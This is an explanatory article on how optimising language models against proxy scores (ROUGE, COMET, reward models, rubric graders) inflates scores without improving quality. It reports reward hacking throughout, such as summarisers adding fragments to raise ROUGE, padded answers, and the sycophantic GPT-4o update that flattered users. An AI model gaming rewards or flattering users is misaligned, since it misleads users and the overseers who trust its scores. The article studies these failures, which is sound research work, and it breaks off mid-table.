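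A plain instruction to write in the style of Cervantes in *Don Quixote* improved style perplexity by 76.7%, about three times as much as the best λ, and reduced fluency perplexity to 7.58. This is a small piece of evidence that written instructions work better than numeric steering. The printed output begins with the instruction, so if the scores included it, the book's title would have helped. In the story a bearded knight with a sword appears outside the narrator's grandparents' house, but the prose is modern. The prompt seems to have changed the subject at least as much as the style.

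The model was TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, and no person rated the outputs. A larger model might tolerate the adjustments better and would probably also follow the written instruction better.

### Training on resemblance to an author

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, used a richer measure and much stronger optimisation. They trained a model to recognise whether two passages are by the same author. It converts each passage into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. They then fine-tuned a story generator with 8 billion parameters, separately for Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy and Mark Twain, with this reward:

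reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The trained generators scored far higher on style than other models. On Liu and colleagues' evaluation scale of 0 to 1, they averaged 0.984 for Austen, 0.962 for Twain, 0.819 for Hardy and 0.807 for Dickens. The best of the other models, OpenAI's much larger GPT-oss-120B, scored between 0.370 and 0.663 when given only a prompt. The comparison favours the trained generators because the same model that scored them had also rewarded them in training.

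The Austen result looks almost too good. A score of 1 marks a level of similarity that only the top quarter of genuine same-author pairs reach, and anything higher also counts as 1. The generated stories averaged close to that level, so they resembled Austen's prose more than two real passages by one author usually resemble each other. The generator may just be consistent, since it aimed at one reference style while real authors vary from book to book. It may also have learned to raise the score through something other than style. Liu and colleagues note that the score may partly reflect vocabulary and subject matter. They kept *Pride and Prejudice* and Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the scoring model's training data, which tests whether the scoring model can handle unfamiliar books, but not whether the generator has learned to exploit it.

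The two smaller parts of the reward were supposed to protect the story. The completeness reward gives full marks to any story of 1,200 to 1,600 words whose last line is "THE END", even if its plot stops halfway. For the content reward, another language model checks that the story follows the requested plot and rates its grammar, clarity, coherence and concision, but it is instructed to "ignore creativity and plot quality". No part of the reward directly measures whether the story reaches a satisfying end.

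These rewards prevent the failure of the legal model, whose essays stopped before the answer. A story without its closing line loses the completeness reward and gets a content score of zero. Together, these penalties can reduce the reward by up to 0.37, which is large compared with the maximum style reward of 0.6. Another rule limits the content score of any story that mentions the author or the book, which stops the generator from simply naming them.

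Liu and colleagues say that narrative completeness remains a challenge, but they report only style scores. Readers therefore can't tell how much the content and completeness rewards rose, or whether the stories got better or worse as stories. Liu and colleagues also warn that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings. The reward is calculated separately for each story, so this loss of variety would not lower it.

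They tested KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.005 and chose 0.0005, a very weak penalty, mainly because smaller weights gave higher rewards and smoother training. But a KL penalty is partly meant to preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Choosing its weight by the reward ignores that benefit and tends to favour a weak penalty whether or not the stories get worse.

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, give further reason to distrust automatic style scores on generated text. They gave each measure a reference text and two candidates, and checked whether it picked the candidate closer in style. Two models built to compare style were right about 92% of the time when the wrong candidate came from a different author and a different kind of writing, but only about 67% of the time when both candidates were the same kind of writing.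 When a language model had written both candidates, one with a sample of the author's work to imitate and one without, the two style models were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of that last drop may come from the generator, since a measure cannot detect a style that the generator failed to imitate. Liu and colleagues' scoring model was also trained to tell novelists apart, so it may do better. Still, a held-out judge would have made their results much more convincing. Jangra and colleagues found that combinations of different measures were more accurate than single ones. Human judges would help too, although in a small check by the same researchers, people agreed with each other about style only 64% of the time.

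## Summaries and translations tuned to automatic scores

Most of the style experiments had no human ratings to compare with their scores. Researchers in summarisation and machine translation have collected many such ratings, often for outputs already optimised for an automatic score. The score usually measures how close an output is to a *reference*, a person's summary or translation of the same text.

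### How ROUGE counts overlap

ROUGE is a family of such scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Researchers usually turn the count into an F1 score, which is low if many of the summary's words don't match or if it misses many of the reference's words:

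F1 = 2 × matching words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library", and two programs offer these summaries:

- "The council approved the plan to close the library."
- "Councillors voted to keep the library open."

The first summary is false, but eight of its nine words match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 16/18, or 89 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. The second is true but shares only "to", "the" and "library" with the reference, so it scores 6/16, or 38. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores are also higher for the false summary.

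### Training a summariser on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) ran an early experiment with ROUGE as a training target in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a model on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a short human-written summary, and compared three objectives.

The first was the ordinary language-modelling objective. The model saw an article and the beginning of its reference summary, and learned to give the next word a high probability. The second was reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article the model wrote one summary by drawing words at random from its probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word. If the random summary scored higher than the other, training made it more likely, and if it scored lower, less likely. The third objective mixed the two:

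mixed loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × language-modelling loss

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which left a weight of 0.0016 for the language-modelling objective. Because γ also had to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses, that weight does not measure the objective's share of the influence.

For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability, meaning how well written it was, and relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The raters did not know which model had written each summary.

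| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered readability by more than two and a half points. Relevance also fell, although overlap with a reference is supposed to indicate whether a summary has the right content. The mixed objective restored both ratings and kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and about two-fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L. Its ratings were about 0.3 points higher than the language-modelling version's, but Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is safer to say that readability recovered than that it improved.

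The ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 came from the version trained on ROUGE alone and the favourable human ratings came from the mixed version, but the abstract attributes both to "our model".

One test article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary from the ROUGE-only model opens with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has", "In 11 races" and finally "And". That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the language-modelling version scored 41.58 and the mixed version 44.00.

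Fragments can raise a summary's score because of how F1 is calculated. An extra word adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it matches, 2 to the top, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current score. For a summary that scores 40, any word with a better than 20% chance of matching is worth adding, and "in" or "and" can easily exceed that when the reference is 50 words long. ROUGE-L also requires the word to come in the right order, but the threshold is the same.

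The language-modelling objective discourages fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has" because they hardly ever occur in summaries that people write. This competing aim is a form of soft guidance, and it does much less for accuracy. In the mixed model's summary of the same article, Button is somebody's team mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. The raters did not score factual accuracy separately.

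Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly, much like the legal model's essays. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the mixed objective kept about 94% of the ROUGE-1 gain, but the researchers collected no human ratings of those summaries.

Later work on summarisation took account of these results. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because that model's output was hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used a mixed objective in all its reinforcement learning experiments and added rewards for important content and for statements that follow logically. Adding these rewards raised ROUGE scores more than using ROUGE as the only reward. Human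 judges preferred the resulting summaries to an older model's, but did not compare them with summaries from the version that had only the ROUGE reward.

### Choosing translations with a learned metric

BLEU, the traditional score for machine translation, also counts overlapping words. Researchers have largely moved on to learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, neural networks that predict how a person would rate a translation. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) reports that these metrics agree with human judgements better than word overlap does. Some learned metrics, called *quality estimation* metrics, compare the translation only with the original text and need no reference translation.

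A translation program can use these metrics to choose among its own outputs. *Reranking* is best-of-n with a quality estimation metric as the proxy. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR) uses a metric that needs a reference, and makes the program's other translations stand in for it:

1. The program samples a number of candidate translations of the same text, for example 20.
2. It takes one candidate and scores it against each of the other 19, as if each of those were the reference.
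3. It averages the 19 scores.
4. It does the same for every other candidate and outputs the one with the highest average.

Suppose the metric scores three candidate translations in pairs, with 0.9 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.55 for C, so the program outputs B. The method favours a translation that resembles many of the others. If the candidates are a fair sample of plausible good references, the chosen translation has the lowest expected loss, or "risk".

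### When the same metric selects and evaluates

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it *metric interference* when the same metric, or a closely related one, is used both to shape outputs and to evaluate them. They cite Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), who showed in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that when a metric is used in this kind of decoding, its scores are biased towards translations selected with it or with a related metric.

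Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to translate from English into Chinese. They compared ordinary decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step, with MBR over 20 candidates. The chrF metric in the table counts overlapping character sequences.

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
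| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Translations scored highest on whichever learned metric was used to select them. Under an earlier rule of thumb, a gain of one COMET point meant that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this is too optimistic when COMET is used to select the translations. The lower BLEU and chrF scores don't prove that quality fell, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference.

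They therefore looked at individual translations. When they compared a 70-billion-parameter version of the model with the small one, both without MBR, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better in more than 70% of cases. When they compared the small model with and without COMET-based MBR, the two metrics agreed in about 63% of cases. The distortion came from the roughly one-third of cases in which MBR raised COMET but lowered chrF. Comparing COMET with human scores for a similar system showed the same kind of distortion.

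Evaluating with a second learned metric does not solve the problem. COMET and BLEURT have similar designs and training data, and selecting translations with BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF almost as much as selecting with COMET did. Selecting with a language model judge has a similar effect. In Chinese-to-English translation, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2 as the judge raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

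Using a metric only to choose training data did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translated examples out of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a metric. Choosing them with the quality estimation metric CometKiwi improved every score, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. Metrics still tended to give higher scores to models trained on data they had selected, but the metric was not used to choose the final outputs, so the optimisation pressure on them was weaker.

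### Whether combining metrics helps

At the 2024 WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, a Tower-v2 system that used the COMET metric for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not with human judges. Pombal and colleagues used these results to test whether an average of several metrics would have ranked the system more accurately. For each pair of systems that included Tower-v2, they compared the confidence that one was better based on metric scores with the confidence based on human judgments, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement.

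| Method of evaluation | All pairs | Pairs with strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET alone | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| Average of four other metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Averaging the other metrics was slightly worse than using COMET, the metric that had selected the translations. This may be because the averaged metrics share an error, which averaging cannot correct. xCOMET, another learned metric, has exactly the same two scores as the average, and CometKiwi has the same score as the average among strong rivals. These matches would occur if all of them ranked Tower-v2 ahead of every rival with near certainty.

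Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. They train a model to predict COMET's score from the other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric selected, then apply it to the suspect translations to estimate the score COMET would have given without interference. MintAdjust beat COMET by 0.0001 across all pairs and by 0.007 among strong rivals. The best of 18 variants reached 0.8656, a gain of almost 0.04, but they identified it on the same data they used to measure the gain.

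Selecting outputs with several metrics looks more promising than selecting with one. Kovacs and colleagues did this in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and Pombal and colleagues report that it gave better agreement with human judgements.

### The 2025 human evaluation

WMT's organisers had more metrics available in 2025, and the gap was still large. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) averaged five metrics for most language pairs, of which three were learned metrics and two were language models acting as judges. There is some reason to mix the two kinds, because *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models ranked whole systems well, while older reference-based metrics were better on individual passages.

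Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in this automatic ranking in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers trained it with GRPO, and *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes a reward that combined several scores, an attempt to avoid relying on one metric. But according to Kocmi and colleagues, the reward included a larger version of one of the ranking's five metrics and the same judging method as two others, though with a different language model. The organisers had included the language-model judges partly to reduce the bias toward systems that select their outputs with metrics.

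Professional translators and other bilingual annotators then marked errors in the translations and, for most language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic ranking.

| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best other system, human score |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
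| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Human evaluators judged 15 of the language pairs that one translation system had won on automatic scores. The system was statistically tied with the best system only for Italian and Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 pairs.

The Arabic result probably has a different cause from the others. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and Kocmi and colleagues note that quality estimation metrics usually don't check for the intended language. Human judges gave scores below 4 to all four of the top systems on the automatic ranking, including some whose developers had not used the same rewards. The organisers named the target language in their instructions to the two language-model judges, but that was not enough to correct the ranking.

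In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organisers had warned in August 2025 that automatic scores might favour systems that use MBR or reranking, and said that human evaluation would replace those scores. The automatic result still circulated as the outcome of the competition. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported first place for Tencent in 30 of 31 language pairs, which matches the automatic ranking. WMT (2026) again specifies human evaluation for the 2026 competition.

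None of this shows that training on metrics made Shy-hunyuan-MT worse. Human judges placed it first in 10 language pairs among openly available systems of up to 20 billion parameters. A system's score can be inflated without the system being over-optimised. To detect over-optimisation, the judges would have to compare the system with its own earlier versions.

### Improvements that people confirmed

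There is good evidence that selecting with a metric can improve translations. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies, including one by Freitag and colleagues, in which people preferred translations produced by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding or similar methods to those from ordinary decoding. At WMT25, human judges ranked Algharb, a system that used both MBR and quality estimation, first for English to Chinese. It scored 88.4, ahead of Gemini at 83.8 and the professional human translation at 82.1, although its automatic rank was no better than Gemini's in that pair or in most others.

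Annotators agreed only weakly on this language pair (a correlation of 0.23), and the developers had also tuned Algharb in other ways, so the result can't show how much the selection contributed.

Training toward a metric can also improve translations. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a multilingual translation model to produce outputs that a quality estimation model scores highly. Translations improved in all of the model's languages, even when the training covered only some of them. The developers confirmed the improvements with both automatic metrics and human evaluation.

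## Length, formatting and approval in chat assistants

A translation metric can compare an output with a reference, but most questions people ask a chat assistant have no reference answer. Developers therefore often rely on reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. These models partly learn to give higher scores to answers that are long, neatly formatted or agreeable, because people tend to choose them.

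### How a preference for length gets into the reward

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = e^score(A) ÷ (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

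If people choose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons and the reward model learns nothing else about the answers, the best fit scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen. Although this preference is weak, a generator trained on the reward scores higher by lengthening every answer, including those that people would have wanted short.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly early reward models favoured length. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply (RLCD). Longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, at 0.55 to 0.72.

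The WebGPT reward model, whose scores correlated most strongly with length, agreed with people's choices only 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data by length, the correlation disappeared, but agreement fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Another training change halved the correlation without reducing agreement, so the model could evidently learn something besides length.

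### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to fine-tune small Llama models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a KL penalty. The answers became longer in all three settings. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the scores before and after training within each bin.

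They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

This reward peaks at the target and falls on either side. Language models simulating human judges compared the results with the starting model's answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
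| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were close enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15.1%, still a small part of the gain.

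Training with a reward for length alone worked about as well as training with the reward models. The simulated judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging only 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers produced an average of 141 tokens and won 48%.

The success of the length-only reward also depended on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

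None of the methods tried for limiting length while keeping the learned reward worked in all three settings. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward kept answers to 128 tokens instead of 230. The reward model scored these shorter answers lower, but simulated judges preferred them to the longer ones 49% of the time. The extra 100 tokens raised the proxy score without measurably improving quality.

### Newer reward models

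Reward models no longer always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of whether five reward models could pick correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. A language model had made solutions two to three times longer without changing the answer. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the longer one and 49.5% when it was the shorter one. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was shorter. One from the Allen Institute for AI was right 81.2% of the time in that case and 56.2% when the correct solution was longer.

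A correction that cancelled the length signal raised the Allen Institute model's score on verbose solutions to 75.5% and left its score on concise ones almost unchanged. The same correction brought the DeBERTa model down to about 46% on both, so its success with verbose solutions had come from their length. The newer models' developers may have overcorrected for the old bias, but the results are not enough to establish why the bias reversed.

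*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures reward models' biases related to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from human votes between pairs of answers. In every pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these pairs wrong.

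### Correcting for one feature

Public leaderboards that rank assistants by people's votes have the same problem. They can correct for length by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose assistant A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of 0.41 points. If votes across many assistants suggest that A's extra length is worth 0.30 points, its adjusted lead is 0.11 points, which means it would win about 53% of votes at equal length. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, introduced this kind of correction for length and formatting in 2024. The correction can be unfair to a longer answer that won because it contained more useful information.

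Correcting the reward used in training also risks introducing another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a recent reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but not on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

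Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the length penalty favoured leaving out phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" because they add tokens, which it would do even if the reward model gave no credit for confidence. Repeating the training with a reward model known to ignore confidence would help separate the two explanations.

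The usual checks would miss the problem under either explanation. Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. One common correction estimates how strongly the scores depend on length in such a collection and subtracts that effect, so the corrected model is bound to pass a test for length bias on the same collection. But the generator then learns to write different answers, whose scores may depend differently on length or confidence.

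Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to make that distinction. They recommend optimising outputs against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

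### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy had already caused a public failure in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

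The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The first explanation describes such ratings as already part of training, so it is unclear how new their use was. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures that would separate the changes' effects.

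Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like the new version. But these tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the update rewarded, so they were not an independent check.

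Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

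### Tracking emojis and stock phrases at Meta

A team at Meta found similar faults in thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained other models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. These models favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often rate only the final answer. They also favoured flattery, because users tend to give the rating at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. The team therefore used the predictions only to help choose training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

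The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. To keep surface features out of it, the team filtered the annotators' comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emojis. It also tracked length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases throughout training. The team compared the answers that annotators chose with those they rejected, because if a phrase was much more common in the chosen answers, the reward model might learn to treat it as a sign of quality. It made the same comparison between the answers that the reward model accepted as training examples and those it rejected, and checked the generator's output after each stage of training.

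The clearest measured effect was on stock phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown". The team wrote a program to remove or reduce them in the training examples and in the conversations used as prompts, and repetitive phrases in real chats fell by 60%. Average length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens across the versions. Emojis were harder to control. The share of answers containing them jumped in versions 11 and 12, and although the team then reduced it, the final share was still 238.5% higher than in version 1.

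Removing a feature from the reward may not stop it from becoming more common. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number the assistant wrote per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the earlier turns of the conversations, whose style the assistant imitates. Another possible cause is that the reward model favoured an excited tone, which would bring emojis with it even if they were never scored.

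Version 12 was the least successful of the eight released to the public. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but on internal conversations this win rate was 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team took this as a sign of over-optimisation and afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 raised engagement again.

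Nie and colleagues partly associate the failure with emojis, but version 11 also used many and had raised the depth of engagement by 18.2%. The team changed its training data, reward models and product features over the same period, and it reports no comparison with a version trained without the tracking. The 60% fall therefore shows that the team could control stock phrases, but not that doing so improved the conversations. Engagement is also a proxy, since people may spend longer with a character without benefiting.

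### Stylistic habits in finished models

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured such habits by comparing the text of finished models with human writing. The comparison covered 24 features in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 mostly small models. On average, the models used headers about 170 times as often as human writers did, "delve into" 37 times as often and bullet points 31 times as often. They used semicolons at only 3.2% of the human rate. Part of the gap is due to genre, as Mahapatra argues, because people usually ask models for explanations, while the human sample mixed many kinds of document.

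Mahapatra also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Two of the four had also learned from human preferences at that stage. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that this training does not make the habits worse. That conclusion is too strong, because the average feature rate rose in three of the four pairs, in one case from 8 to 105 times the human rate. Headers account for more than four-fifths of that 105, and a real difference is hard to detect when one feature dominates an average. But "delve into" was most common in a model without instruction tuning, so preference training can't be the only source of these habits.

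In Mahapatra's one training experiment, small models were trained from scratch with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, which is not a proxy for quality. Mahapatra recommends the strongest bonus, but it raised perplexity from 48 to 787, which suggests barely coherent text. The weakest bonus brought the average feature rate closest to the human level, at 0.96 times that level.

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, found that models also repeat phrases more than people do. In 8 million words of generated text, the number of different four-word sequences was 69% of the total, compared with 89% in a human sample of the same size. This finding also describes finished text and doesn't show why models repeat phrases more.

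### Dense prose and the length penalty

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) combined measurements of finished models with a training experiment. They examined nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family, for features that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading, such as rare word combinations, stacks of three or more nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites". All nine models used more rare combinations and more of these mismatched verbs than highly rated essays by American school students.

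To check that the content was not responsible for these features, Clark and colleagues translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the meaning. Most of the features became rarer. Translation favours common phrases whatever the source, but this does not fully explain the drop, because text from older Llama models changed much less.

The study did not test any readers, so the difficulty is inferred from the features. It also lacked access to the leading models' training. In the open Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model, which suggests that later training contributes to them. The trend is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

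Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code favours dense text because it rewards right answers and not clear ones, while the space available for text is limited. This pressure would run opposite to the one that Singhal and colleagues found, where human preferences made answers longer. To test whether it could change a model's grammar, they used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to turn lists of facts into sentences, with this reward:

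reward = 1 if correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

Many of the facts had two equally correct wordings, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote", which is one token shorter. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty, 0.01 per token, made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time. With no length penalty, this rate varied from 0% to 100% between runs. The model also learned to leave out "that" in phrases that were not in its training, such as "sure that the door was locked". Of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

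The experiment is direct evidence that a length penalty can change grammatical features that are not part of the reward. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, since omitting "that" is very different from writing the dense prose readers complain about.

With a KL penalty the change was more gradual, and Clark and colleagues derive how large it should be. If β is the weight of the KL penalty and the short wording saves Δ tokens, the best strategy under the combined objective multiplies the odds of the short wording by e^(λΔ/β). If β is 0.04, as in the experiment, and the reference model uses both wordings equally often, saving one token raises the share of the short wording to 56% at λ = 0.01 and to 92% at λ = 0.1. Without a KL penalty, only the length of training limits the change.

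Clark and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because the formula depends on λ keeping its intended size. In the legal model's reward, that division had cancelled the small weight on length.

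## Answers graded against checklists

A reward model gives an answer a single score without showing what earned it. For questions with no checkable answer, developers can use a checklist, or *rubric*, instead. Each prompt comes with its own weighted criteria, a language model marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

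People can read and correct each criterion, but the sum is still a proxy.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a real training checklist for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation in young children. The table applies three of the checklist's 16 criteria, with weights made up for illustration, to a one-sentence answer and a long one.

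| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Met | Met |
| Includes a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Gives the age range briefly | 2 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.8** |

The user asked only for an age range, but the long answer scores higher, so GRPO would make answers like it more likely. A false statement about treatment would not lower the long answer's score unless a criterion covered it.

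### Graders that credit unmet criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways this training can fail: the grader can make mistakes, or the checklist can be incomplete. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

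Three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained models' answers against the same checklists, so any gap between their scores and the grader's comes from the grading. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
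|---|---|---|
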